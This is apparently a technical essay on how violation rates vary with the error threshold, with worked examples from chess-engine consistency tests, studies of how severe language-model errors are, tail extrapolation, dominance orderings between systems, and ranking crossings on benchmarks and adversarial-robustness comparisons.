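| 1.0 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

The columns don't fairly compare how hard the checks are, because board transformations used the worst of seven differences on artificial positions, while the other checks used a single difference on positions from real games. The random positions also give lower rates of severe violations than a search for bad cases would.

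For board transformations, the violation rate falls by 14.1 percentage points between 0.05 and 0.1, or 2.8 points per 0.01 of extra tolerance. Between 0.5 and 0.75, it falls by 0.07 points, about a thousandth as much per 0.01. A user whose tolerance is near 0.05 therefore needs to know that tolerance precisely.

### Curves that are high only at the strict end

The violation rate for forced moves drops from 6.3% to 0.4% when the threshold doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, then falls more gradually. The engine makes many small errors on this check and very few large ones.

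Measurement noise produces the same shape, so the evaluator should compare the curve with one from running the same inputs repeatedly. Noise is not a good explanation in the chess tests, because Fluri and colleagues ran the engine in a deterministic set-up and describe the remaining randomness as negligible.

The rule itself may also hold only approximately. Playing a recommended move removes some uncertainty about the game, so a small change in rating is legitimate. Fluri and colleagues estimate this change at around 1/N, where N is the number of moves left, counting each player's moves separately. With 20 moves left, that is about 0.05, so some of the 19.5% of positions above this threshold may not contain a mistake. This does not apply to forced moves, since the next position is already certain.

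### Long tails

Some curves fall quickly at first and then approach zero slowly, because a few errors are much larger than the rest. Logarithmic axes make it easier to describe how slowly. A curve that is straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic (a semi-log plot) is exponential, which means each fixed increase in the threshold divides the violation rate by the same factor. A curve that is straight when both axes are logarithmic (a log-log plot) is a power law, which means each doubling of the threshold divides the rate by the same factor.

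*Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (Sornette, 2007) illustrates the difference between thin and heavy tails with height and wealth. Nobody is twice as tall as a typical adult, but many people are ten or a hundred times as rich. Wealth roughly follows a power law.

The slope between two points on each plot is

log-log slope = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(τ₂/τ₁)

semi-log slope = ln(V₂/V₁) / (τ₂ − τ₁).

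For board transformations between thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1, ln(6.1/20.2) is −1.197. Dividing that by ln 2 gives a log-log slope of −1.7, and dividing it by 0.05 gives a semi-log slope of −23.9.

| Thresholds | Log-log slope | Semi-log slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 | −1.7 | −23.9 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | −2.5 | −15.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −2.7 | −7.6 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −3.7 | −6.0 |

An exponential curve has a constant semi-log slope. This curve's semi-log slope shrinks to a quarter of its initial size, so the curve falls more slowly than an exponential. A power law has a constant log-log slope, but this curve's log-log slope more than doubles in size, so the curve falls more and more steeply than the power law that fits it at the strictest thresholds.

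The log-log slope also shows how a proportional change in the threshold affects the violation rate. For thresholds between 0.05 and 0.1, a 10% increase removes about 15% of the violations, and for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.75, it removes about 30%. A small change in the threshold moves the violation rate by the most percentage points at the strict end, although it removes the largest share of the remaining violations in the tail.

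The published rates are rounded, which limits these conclusions. A rate of 0.02% could be anything from 0.015% to 0.025%, and the last log-log slope could be anything from −3.0 to −4.6. The curve still steepens at the end, because the slope before it is no steeper than −2.9. But the rounded rates are also consistent with a curve that is exactly exponential from 0.25 to 0.75, or exactly a power law from 0.1 to 0.5. The rate at 1.0 doesn't help, because the table gives only an upper limit.

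The stretched exponential, in which V(τ) is proportional to exp(−(τ/d)^c), lies between the two. It is an ordinary exponential when c = 1, and Sornette shows that it approaches a power law as c goes to zero, provided that the scale d also shrinks. If c is 0.35 and the curve starts from the measured 20.2%, a suitable d gives rates of 6.1%, 0.75%, 0.09% and 0.02% at the next four thresholds. These match the measured rates except at 0.25, where the formula gives 0.75% and the engine's rate was 0.6%. The difference is about 300 positions, too many to attribute to chance.

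The recommended-moves curve looks much more like a power law, with log-log slopes of −2.9, −2.8, −2.7 and −2.7. But because of rounding, the last slope could be anywhere from −1.3 to −4.8, so the line may bend in either direction.

Even with unrounded data, the type of tail is hard to identify. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) examined 24 data sets and found it extremely difficult to tell a power law from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution. Nine of the sets, including the sizes of cities and the severity of wars, were compatible with a power law, a log-normal and a stretched exponential. *Stretched exponential distributions in Nature and Economy* notes that log-log plots are often straight over only part of their range. Evaluators usually don't need to identify the type of tail, because users need the rate at their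 own threshold.

Checking that the tail is real is more important. Wrong reference answers and mixed-up units can produce a few enormous errors, so someone should read the largest ones. In the chess tests, the largest errors included genuine blunders. In one position from a master-level game, playing Leela's recommended move cut its estimate of Black's chance of winning from 68% to zero.

Pooling different kinds of cases can also make a tail look heavier. If the errors fall off exponentially in two groups, but faster in one than in the other, the combined curve falls more slowly than an exponential. Plotting each group separately would reveal this.

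### Steps

A curve drops suddenly at a threshold if many cases have an error of exactly that size. A repeated mistake, such as always using the wrong time zone, can cause this, but so can a coarse scale. Forecasts in multiples of 5%, for example, can differ only by multiples of 0.05.

Fluri and colleagues ran the same checks on Stockfish, another chess engine. For the version that rates positions with a neural network, board transformations gave these results:

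| Difference in rating above | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.8% |
| 1.0 | under 0.01% |

The curve falls slowly up to a threshold of 0.75, where about 1,600 of the 200,000 positions (0.8%) are still violations, but fewer than 20 remain at 1.0. The rating scale probably explains much of this drop. Stockfish gives a rating of exactly 1 once it is confident enough of a win, whereas Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate. If Stockfish rates a position as a certain win and its mirror image as a draw, the error is exactly 1, so it does not exceed a threshold of 1.0 and is not counted as a violation there. The individual errors would show whether this explains the drop, and whether the rate at 0.99 is close to 0.8% or to zero.

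### Curves that never reach zero

When errors have a maximum size, the curve must reach zero there. If it levels off above zero well before that point, or levels off above zero when errors have no maximum, some cases are violations at every threshold a user might accept. Causes already discussed include missing answers with an infinite error size, items that require an exact match, and false alarms by the grader. Counting the missing answers and plotting exact-match items separately accounts for the first two, and people can check the remaining violations for false alarms.

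If the violation rate stays high as the error threshold increases, the system sometimes gives answers that are far from correct, such as a delivery time on the wrong day. Tolerating larger errors will not help the user, and the developer has to find the cause.

A measured rate of zero does not prove that the true rate is zero. When Fluri and colleagues used a program to search for bad chess positions, the first run found no differences in rating above 1.0, but the second run found at least one.

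### Tail slopes in ERRORQUAKE

The thresholds in the chess tests apply to a numerical rating. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) applied similar methods to the severity of factual errors. Each of 21 open-weight language models answered 10,000 questions, and AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A correct answer scores 0, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, and an invented court case scores 4.

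Wang summarised each model's tail with a formula from the study of earthquakes, the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm,

where N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of m or more. This is a straight line on a semi-log plot. If b is 1, each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer, and a smaller b means a longer tail. Wang estimated b from the errors at or above a cutoff m₀, using

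b = 0.434 / (m̄ − m₀ + 0.25),

where m̄ is their average severity. A computer chose the cutoff separately for each model, by finding where the formula fitted best.

In the main example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 0.586, but their tail slopes were 0.655 and 1.122. Taken at face value, each extra point of severity makes errors 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B, so DeepSeek-V3.2 should make severe errors far more often.

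Wang gives the rates directly, from a subset of about 4,000 questions. At a severity of 3 or more, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B each made 17 errors, or 4,261 and 4,260 per million answers, respectively.

The slopes differ mainly because they describe different parts of the two curves. In the results for all 10,000 questions, the computer chose a cutoff of 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which includes every error, and 2.5 for Ministral-14B. Applying Wang's formula to the published rates from the smaller subset, with the same cutoff for both, gives these slopes:

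| Cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 0.93 | 1.12 |

The gap at 2.5 is based on only 44 and 73 errors and is no larger than its standard error. Some models do have different tails. When Wang used the same cutoff for all the models, 22 to 38 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different slopes at cutoffs from 1.5 to 2.5, and only two pairs did at 3.0.

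The slope is also a weak indicator of how many severe errors a model makes. Qwen2.5-7B had a steeper slope than DeepSeek-V3.2 and a lower overall error rate, but four times as many errors at a severity of 3 or more. Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between the slope and the directly measured share of errors that were severe was only 0.13.

#### Model size and the cutoff

Wang reports that larger models have longer tails. Among 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, the rank correlation between size and b was −0.56. The correlation was +0.84 with a fixed cutoff of 1.5 and +0.79 with a cutoff of 0.5.

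Wang interprets the negative correlation to mean that larger models make fewer small slips, but that a higher proportion of their serious errors are very severe. The choice of cutoffs may explain some of the correlation instead. In the subset of 4,000 questions, the two lowest slopes among the dense models were 0.574 for Seed-OSS-36B, the largest, and 0.619 for Gemma-2-27B. Both are identical to the slopes at a cutoff of 0.5, so they include all the small errors, unlike the slopes of the other 12 models. With all 10,000 questions, the cutoff for Seed-OSS-36B moved to 2.5 and its slope rose to 0.904.

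#### Forecasting severe errors from small ones

If the tail followed the formula, an evaluator could count the small errors and calculate how many severe ones to expect. Wang tested this by fitting the formula to each model's errors on the two easiest question levels, then predicting the number of errors of severity 3 or more on the two hardest.

The predictions ranked the models only weakly. Their rank correlation with the actual counts was 0.44, below the target of 0.75 that Wang had set in advance. The predictions were too low by a factor of more than 1.5 for 17 of the 21 models. The other four (19%) were within a factor of 1.5, against a target of 65%.

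The slopes for easy and hard questions were similar, averaging 0.92 and 0.96. The forecasts failed because the hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. The test therefore combines two kinds of extrapolation, from small errors to large ones and from easy questions to hard ones, and the second caused much of the failure. A user whose cases are harder than the evaluator's would have the same problem.

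Small errors may also have different causes from large ones. Three people classified the errors in a sample of answers. At severities from 0.5 to 1, 71% were failures to recall a fact and none were fabrications. In the upper half of the scale, 14% were failures of recall and 39% were fabrications. The rate of small errors, such as misremembered dates, is therefore unlikely to reliably predict how often a model makes large ones, such as inventing a court case.

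#### How far to trust the severity scores

The judges often disagreed. Wang measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly and about 0 when their scores are unrelated. The correlation was 0.37 for a single judge and 0.55 for the average of two. An audit of 340 answers with a score of 2 found that 33.5% deserved 0 or 0.5. The figures from a pilot with 100 answers imply that the judges gave nine answers a score of 3 or more and that the human rater agreed on only two. The absolute rates of severe errors are therefore probably too high.

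Human raters did better. Three people scored 519 answers, with an agreement of 0.66 for one rater and 0.85 for the average of three. Slopes based on their scores ranked 15 models in nearly the same order as the AI judges' slopes (correlation 0.89), though Wang acknowledges that about 35 answers per model is too few for a precise slope. Wang also reports that when humans scored 186,521 answers, 85 pairs of models had similar error rates but different slopes, compared with 31 under the AI judges. The paper describes only the smaller study in detail.

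Some of the curves' shapes probably come from how the answers were judged. Phi-3.5-mini's curve has a large step at 2.0, where 18% of its answers scored, compared with only 0.5% at 1.5 and 0.3% at 2.5. The judges rarely gave half points, so most half-point scores come from averaging two judges. Only 95 of this model's 4,000 answers had two scores, because the second judge nearly always failed to return one.

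Wang set targets for three further checks in advance, and two failed:

| Check | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranking of slopes with seven severity levels instead of nine | correlation above 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Same ranking with five levels | correlation above 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Same ranking after correcting for scores that were too high | correlation above 0.85 | 0.847 |
| Stable slopes with half the questions | variation below 0.15 | 0.143 |

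The miss on over-scoring is trivial, but the results for fewer levels are a serious problem. If merging neighbouring levels changes the order of the models this much, the ranking depends heavily on fine distinctions that the judges could not make reliably. The direct counts of severe errors also depend on the judges, but at least not on a fitted line or its cutoff.

### Extending the tail beyond the data

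Users who worry about rare, severe errors will want the violation rate at thresholds beyond the largest errors in the test. The chess data show how uncertain such an estimate can be. For board transformations, the rate was 0.09% at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.02% at 0.75. A power law through these two points gives 0.0015% at 1.5, while an exponential gives 0.0002%. Both curves are consistent with the measured rate of under 0.01% at 1.0. The two estimates differ by a factor of seven, but in 200,000 positions that means about three violations versus less than one.

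Both also assume that nothing new happens at larger errors. Sornette uses the term "kings" for events larger than the extrapolated tail would suggest, which may have separate causes. GPT-3.5-turbo's negation errors are a modest example. Someone who fitted a smooth curve to its small inconsistencies would not have predicted a separate group of errors from misreading "not".

An estimate that is too low can hide a real failure, and one that is too high can cause false alarms or misdirect auditors (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026).

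Jones, Tong and colleagues provide the best evidence for extrapolation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measured the probability that each of many queries would make a model produce harmful output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The share of queries whose probability exceeds τ, as a function of τ, is a violation-rate curve with that probability as the error size. They transformed each probability p to −ln(−ln p), fitted a straight line to the logarithm of this share using only the ten riskiest queries, and extended the line.

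The forecasts used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000. In tests of misuse, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Fitting the tail alone also worked better than fitting a log-normal distribution to all the queries. Across all settings in these tests, the tail method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal.

This was easier than Wang's forecast because the small and large sets of queries came from the same source and Jones and colleagues had enough data to check the forecasts against what happened. They warn that a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test. A developer can use a forecast within a factor of ten to see that a risk deserves attention, but not to establish that a system meets a limit of one violation in 100,000.

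Another option is to collect more data in the tail. With N random cases, an evaluator can expect only N × V(τ) violations, so ordinary sampling provides very little information about rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a sequence of easier steps to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. For answer length, it works like this:

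1. Draw random prompts and find the length that, say, the longest 10% of answers exceed.
2. Make small random changes to the prompts behind those answers, and keep only changes whose answers also exceed that length. The changes have to follow rules that preserve the original probabilities of the prompts.
3. Find the length that the longest 10% of the new answers exceed, and repeat until a good share of them exceed the target length.
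4. Multiply the shares together. If two rounds of 10% lead to a set in which 30% of answers exceed the target, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%.

An ordinary search for bad cases also finds long answers, but it does not show how common they are. Eshra and colleagues applied their method to 12 models, using as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. Their prompts were random strings of text fragments rather than real requests, and the researchers say the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. The method also needs new cases on demand, so it cannot extend a fixed set of past deliveries.

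Without such data, the evaluator should describe the tail only as far as there are observed violations. Wang required at least 30 errors above the cutoff before fitting a slope, which is a reasonable minimum for describing a curve's shape but not for ranking models by it. For Leela's board transformations, the curve should end at 0.75, where about 40 violations remain. The evaluator can report the upper limit of 0.01% at 1.0 but should give no estimate at 1.5.

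## Comparing systems when their curves cross

If one system's violation-rate curve lies below another's at every threshold, an evaluator can recommend that system without knowing which threshold a user needs. If the curves cross, the better system depends on the threshold.

### Dominance

System A dominates system B if V_A(τ) ≤ V_B(τ) at every threshold τ, and V_A(τ) < V_B(τ) at some. This matters even to users who have no threshold and simply lose more as errors get larger. Let L(E) be the cost of an error of size E, and suppose that L never falls as E grows. If A dominates B, then A's expected cost is no greater than B's. The proof takes three steps:

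1. Subtract the constant L(0) from the cost of every error, for both systems, so that no cost is negative. The expected cost is then the integral of P(L(E) > c) over all c from 0 upwards.
2. Because L never falls, the errors that cost more than c are all the errors above some size t. Their probability is V(t), or, if an error of exactly t also costs more than c, the limit of V(s) as s rises to t.
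3. In both cases the probability for A is no higher than for B. This holds for every c, so it holds for the integral.

The converse is also true. If A's curve is above B's at even one threshold τ, B is better for a user who is unharmed by errors up to τ and harmed equally by all larger ones.

The proof assumes the harm from an error depends only on its size. A dominant delivery predictor can still be worse on particular deliveries, and if those deliveries carry medicines, the customer may be better off with the other predictor.

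When both systems have the same number of cases, sorting each system's errors from smallest to largest shows whether one dominates the other. System A dominates system B if each of A's errors is no larger than the error in the same position on B's list, and at least one is smaller. Neither courier product dominates the other. The first product has the smaller error in the first six positions, they tie at 6 minutes in the seventh, and the second product has the smaller error in the last three.

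Fluri and colleagues found what looks like dominance when they varied how far the chess engine Leela searches. These are the results for recommended moves, where playing the engine's own choice should leave its rating about the same:

| Difference in rating above | 1 search node | 100 nodes | 400 nodes | 3,200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 53.9% | 31.5% | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 32.9% | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
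| 0.25 | 11.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.07% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.5% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

More search did not raise the violation rate at any of these thresholds, including at the three settings left out of the table. The size of the benefit varied by threshold: going from 400 nodes to 3,200 cut the rate to a third at a threshold of 0.05 and to roughly a seventh at 0.25.

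A table like this can sometimes rule out crossings between its thresholds too. Because violation rates cannot rise as the threshold increases, A's curve stays below B's between two adjacent thresholds if A's rate at the lower threshold is below B's rate at the higher one. With 400 nodes the rate above 0.05 is 19.5%, which is less than the 32.9% above 0.1 with one node, and the same holds for every later pair of rows. The one-node curve is therefore higher everywhere between 0.05 and 1.0. With 3,200 nodes the rate above 0.05 is 6.5%, which is more than the 2.6% above 0.1 with 400 nodes, so the table alone cannot exclude a crossing between those two curves from 0.05 to 0.1.

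### What a crossing means

The courier products' curves meet at 5 minutes and separate again at 6, so the first product suits stricter customers and the second suits more lenient ones. Knowing this is more useful than knowing which product is better overall, so an evaluator should report the crossing point and the size of the gap on each side as findings.

Fluri and colleagues' results contain a crossing between two versions of the chess engine Stockfish. One version rates positions with a neural network and the other with rules that chess experts wrote by hand. The researchers gave the handwritten version about 4.1 million search nodes per position and the network version 81,000, so that both would match Leela's playing strength. These are the results for forced moves, where a player has only one legal move:

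| Difference in rating above | Neural network | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| 0.1 | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.02% | under 0.01% |

The network version is more consistent at thresholds of 0.1 and below, and the handwritten version is more consistent at 0.25 and above. With at least 200,000 positions per version, chance cannot explain the gaps on either side. Fluri and colleagues say that the handwritten version performs better. That is true at all six thresholds on their other three checks, but only at the higher thresholds on this one.

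When the researchers cut the handwritten version to 81,000 nodes as well, its curve for recommended moves also crossed the network version's. The handwritten version had fewer violations at thresholds up to 0.25 (4.4% against 5.1%) and more at 1.0 (0.05% against 0.02%). The published rates put the crossing between 0.25 and 0.5, but the rates at 0.5 (1.2% and 1.1%) could be nearly equal before rounding.

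To establish that the curves cross, an evaluator needs one threshold where A is clearly better and another where B is clearly better. A confidence band for the difference between the curves will show both, and the crossing lies between them, where the band includes zero. A crossing far into the tail is weak evidence unless many cases support it, because two or three unlucky cases can push the better system's curve above its competitor's.

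Rescaling the errors of both systems in a way that preserves their order, such as squaring them all, moves a crossing to the rescaled threshold but cannot remove it. An error measure that changes the order of the cases can create or remove crossings.

### One engine, two ways of choosing positions

Two curves can also cross when they describe the same system. In the chess experiment that compared random positions with positions from a search program, the engine was Leela with 1,600 nodes in both cases. Only the way of choosing positions was meant to differ. The program started with 1,000 random positions, favoured those with the largest differences in rating, swapped pieces between them and made small random changes. It did this for up to 20 generations, then started again with new positions until it had analysed 50,000. Fluri and colleagues ran it three times:

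| Difference in rating above | Random | Search, run 1 | Search, run 2 | Search, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The curves for the search and for random positions cross at a threshold of about 0.1 in every run. Fluri and colleagues write that the search finds up to nine times as many failures as random positions do, which is true of the first run at a threshold of 0.75. At 0.05, the search found about 40% fewer in the same run. The search is therefore better for finding blunders, and random positions are better for collecting examples of slight inconsistency.

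The crossing does not show whether Leela is consistent enough to use, and neither curve measures the violation rate in real games. The error measure may also differ between the two methods. The search compared each position only with its 180° rotation, whereas the main random test took the largest of seven differences. If the random positions in this comparison were also scored by the largest of seven differences, that alone would raise their rates at every threshold. This could explain the gap at 0.05, and it would mean that the search's advantage in the tail is larger than the table suggests.

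### Weaker forms of dominance

Economists and statisticians have developed ways to rank two distributions whose curves cross. They all require some assumption about what users care about.

**Second-order dominance** assumes that each extra unit of error costs at least as much as the one before. For errors, A dominates B in this sense if

∫ V_A(u) du ≤ ∫ V_B(u) du, with both integrals running from τ to infinity, for every τ.

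Each integral is the average amount by which errors exceed τ, counting errors below τ as zero. Any loss that grows with error at a constant or increasing rate is a constant plus a weighted sum of these excesses, so the system with the smaller integrals also has the lower expected loss.

For the courier products, the average excess over 0 minutes is 8.1 minutes for the first and 5.1 for the second. Over 2 minutes it is 6.5 and 3.1, and over 6 minutes 4.6 and 0. The second product dominates in this sense. A shortcut applies when two curves cross only once. The system that is better at the lenient end then has second-order dominance if its average error is no larger than the other's.

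A restaurant that needs predictions accurate to within 2 minutes should still buy the first product. Its loss jumps when the error passes 2 minutes and then stays the same, whereas second-order dominance assumes that loss rises steadily with error. The same is true of every user with a fixed error threshold, so second-order dominance cannot replace the curve when the deployment threshold is unknown.

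**Almost dominance**, which Leshno and Levy introduced in 2002 for comparing investments, allows a small violation of ordinary dominance. The evaluator divides the area between the curves where the preferred system is worse by the total area between them, and checks that the ratio is below a chosen cutoff. For the second courier product, the area is 1.6 minutes where it is worse and 4.6 minutes where it is better, so the ratio is 1.6/6.2, or 26%. The ratio is below 50% exactly when the preferred system has the smaller average error, so a cutoff has to be much lower than 50% to add information to a comparison of averages.

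Researchers have used both orderings to compare language models. *Deep Dominance* (Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, 2019) applies almost dominance to two models' scores over many training runs, with a cutoff of 50%. Its version pairs the sorted scores and squares the gaps, which gives large gaps much more weight. For the courier products, this lowers the ratio from 26% to 3.7%, mostly because of the single forty-minute error. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) tests for first- and second-order dominance between models' scores on following instructions and avoiding toxic output. Second-order dominance suits that purpose because very bad answers are the main concern, but a user with a fixed limit on toxicity would still need the curves.

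### How a ranking of 21 models changes with the threshold

With many systems, some curves will almost certainly cross, and the question becomes how much of the ranking stays the same across thresholds. Feng ranked 21 models at nine tolerances, using a subset of 1,200 JevBench tests. The score is an average pass rate, so it rises with the tolerance.

| Tolerance | Rank correlation with 0.05 | Pairs in a different order | Largest move | Average score |
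|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.74 | 42 | 14 places | 41.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 31 | 9 | 55.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 20 | 6 | 62.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.98 | 10 | 3 | 66.0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 71.7 |
| 0.075 | 0.97 | 12 | 3 | 76.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 17 | 4 | 79.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.78 | 41 | 12 | 84.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 58 | 15 | 87.2 |

Feng also reports Kendall's rank correlation K, which gives the number of pairs that change order. If no scores are tied, 210 × (1 − K)/2 of the 210 pairs of models are in a different order at 0.05 than at the other tolerance. The curves of each such pair cross somewhere between the two tolerances.

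Feng concludes that the ranking barely changes between 0.03 and 0.1, where the rank correlation is at least 0.95 and Open-Jev-9B stays first. This is fair, because the reversals in that range may involve only models that were too close to separate. At 0.05, the test results separate 172 of the 210 pairs, and all 17 reversals at 0.1 could be among the other 38. At 0.2, 58 pairs are reversed, so at least 20 of them must be pairs that the results at 0.05 had separated.

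At a tolerance of 0.001, a model passes only if its answers agree to about the third decimal place. Few models achieve this by judging the text well, but some do it by design. CLM, for example, scores each answer option independently, so removing one option doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others. A model that reads all the options together may shift its answer slightly and fail. CLM rises from 16th place at 0.05 to second at 0.001, even though it picks the right answer only 63.5% of the time and, at 0.05, passes only 21% of the tests in which a weaker claim should be at least as probable as a stronger one.

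At a tolerance of 0.2, most tests pass, so the scores are close together near the top and small differences decide the order. Models with many medium-sized errors gain the most. Two thirds of the violations by a model called Verdict lie between 0.05 and 0.2, and it rises from 20th place to fifth. JevAny-Gemma-4B ranks first at 0.15 and Jebadiah 9B at 0.2. The dummy model that ignores the text scores 95.3, still higher than all 21 models, which suggests that a ranking at this tolerance is little help in choosing a model.

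### Crossings in adversarial robustness

Risse and colleagues compared image classifiers trained in different ways to resist attacks. The classifiers are small and now old, but their curves cross clearly. The threshold is the largest change an attacker may make to any pixel value, on a scale where 1 is the full range from dark to bright. The table gives the share of images each classifier gets wrong. These rates rise from top to bottom because a higher threshold allows larger changes to the input.

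| Largest change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin and adversarial training | Margin for several measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, is the best method at 1/255 and the worst of the four defences at 8/255. There it is only one point behind the next-worst defence, but 19 points behind the robust loss, a training method based on provable bounds. All three thresholds are within the range that researchers normally used for these images, so a paper reporting only one of them could have recommended either method.

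Risse and colleagues also proved that testing at more thresholds does not completely remove the problem. For any two finite lists with no thresholds in common, there are two classifiers and a dataset such that one classifier is better at every threshold on the first list and the other is better at every threshold on the second. The same can happen with ordinary error sizes. If system A has errors of 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5, and system B has errors of 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5, their average errors are equal, but A has fewer violations at thresholds of 1 and 3, and B has fewer at 2 and 4. An evaluator who has recorded the individual errors can avoid the problem by plotting the whole curve.

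Whether two curves cross can depend on how the evaluator measures the attacker's change. Göpfert and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier, switching between three common measures only stretches or compresses the curve horizontally. But the amount differs between classifiers, and Risse and colleagues give an example in which two curves cross under one measure but not another.

### When the cutoff changes the output

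A ranking can also change with the decision cutoff, which calls for a different remedy. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven ways of showing which parts of an image influenced a classifier. Each method gives every pixel a score from 0 to 1. For 500 images of skin lesions, Aksoy marked the pixels that scored above a cutoff and measured their overlap with the lesion on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

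A method called LIME scored 0.157 at cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The other six methods got worse as the cutoff rose, and the best of them, XRAI, went from 0.278 to 0.233 to 0.148. LIME therefore rose from fourth place to second to first.

Aksoy's figure of more than 200 percentage points compares one method's score at a single cutoff with its result over all cutoffs. It therefore does not measure how much the choice of threshold can alter rankings, although Aksoy presents it that way. Rankings do reverse between cutoffs, but this matters less than a crossing of violation-rate curves would, because the user can choose the cutoff. A fair comparison would use one set of images to choose each method's best cutoff and another set to test it. Among the three cutoffs here, XRAI's best score is well above LIME's.

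### A conclusion that held at every threshold tried

Some conclusions do not depend on the ranking of close competitors, and these tend to be less sensitive to the threshold. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined whether benchmark results justify calling a model "state of the art". For ten public leaderboards, Oh compared up to 20 top models in pairs and called a pair fragile if the model with the better average failed any of three tests:

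- its average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks;
- it wins on more than 60% of tasks;
- reversing the result would require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

On the leaderboard for MMLU, a 57-subject exam, 39% of pairs were fragile. Oh then varied each of the three thresholds while holding the other two fixed, and the share stayed above 30%. The conclusion that many leads are fragile therefore does not depend on one arbitrary choice of threshold.

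However, this check is weaker than it sounds. A pair is fragile if it fails any one test, so pairs that fail another test stay fragile when a single test is relaxed. At the original thresholds, 34% of pairs failed the test of wins and 35% failed the test of removing tasks. Because Oh relaxed only one test at a time, the share of fragile pairs could not fall below 34%. Relaxing all three tests together would have been more informative.

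Oh also writes that the share stays above 50% on all ten leaderboards even at the most lenient setting of any one threshold. This conflicts with the paper's main results, in which four leaderboards start between 39% and 46%, since relaxing a test can only lower the share.

Fragile pairs were most common among the ten best models on the MMLU leaderboard. Crossings are also likely to matter most among these models, because a small change in the threshold can reverse a small lead.

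### Steady progress that looks sudden

Even when every new system dominates the last, the threshold affects how fast progress appears to be. Suppose that errors follow an exponential distribution, V(τ) = exp(−τ/μ), where μ is the average error, and that each new version of a system halves the average:

| Average error | V(1) | V(0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 67% |
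| 0.125 | 0.03% | 45% |

If the error halves at each step, a user with a threshold of 1 sees most of the improvement in the first step and would conclude that progress is slowing, while a user with a threshold of 0.1 sees little improvement at first and then larger and larger gains.

With exponentially distributed errors, halving the average error can lower the violation rate by at most 25 percentage points, from 50% to 25%. The change is more abrupt when a system's errors are all about the same size. If every error equalled the average, a user with a threshold of 0.3 would see violation rates of 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%.

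Tasks with many steps have a similar effect if one wrong step ruins the answer. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, and the chance of getting each one right rises from 80% to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%. The average number of wrong steps halves each time, from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.5. The share of perfect answers rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 60%.

The choice of scoring method was at the centre of a debate about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring caused many of these jumps. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong characters or word pieces, instead of requiring an exact match, performance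 improved smoothly with size. Larger test sets also showed that small models did better than chance, which smaller test sets could not detect.

Wei replied later in 2023 that people often want an exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is no more useful to them than an answer that is further off. This is a good reason to report the strict end of the curve. It is also consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation, because a system's errors can shrink steadily while its usefulness to someone with a strict threshold rises suddenly.

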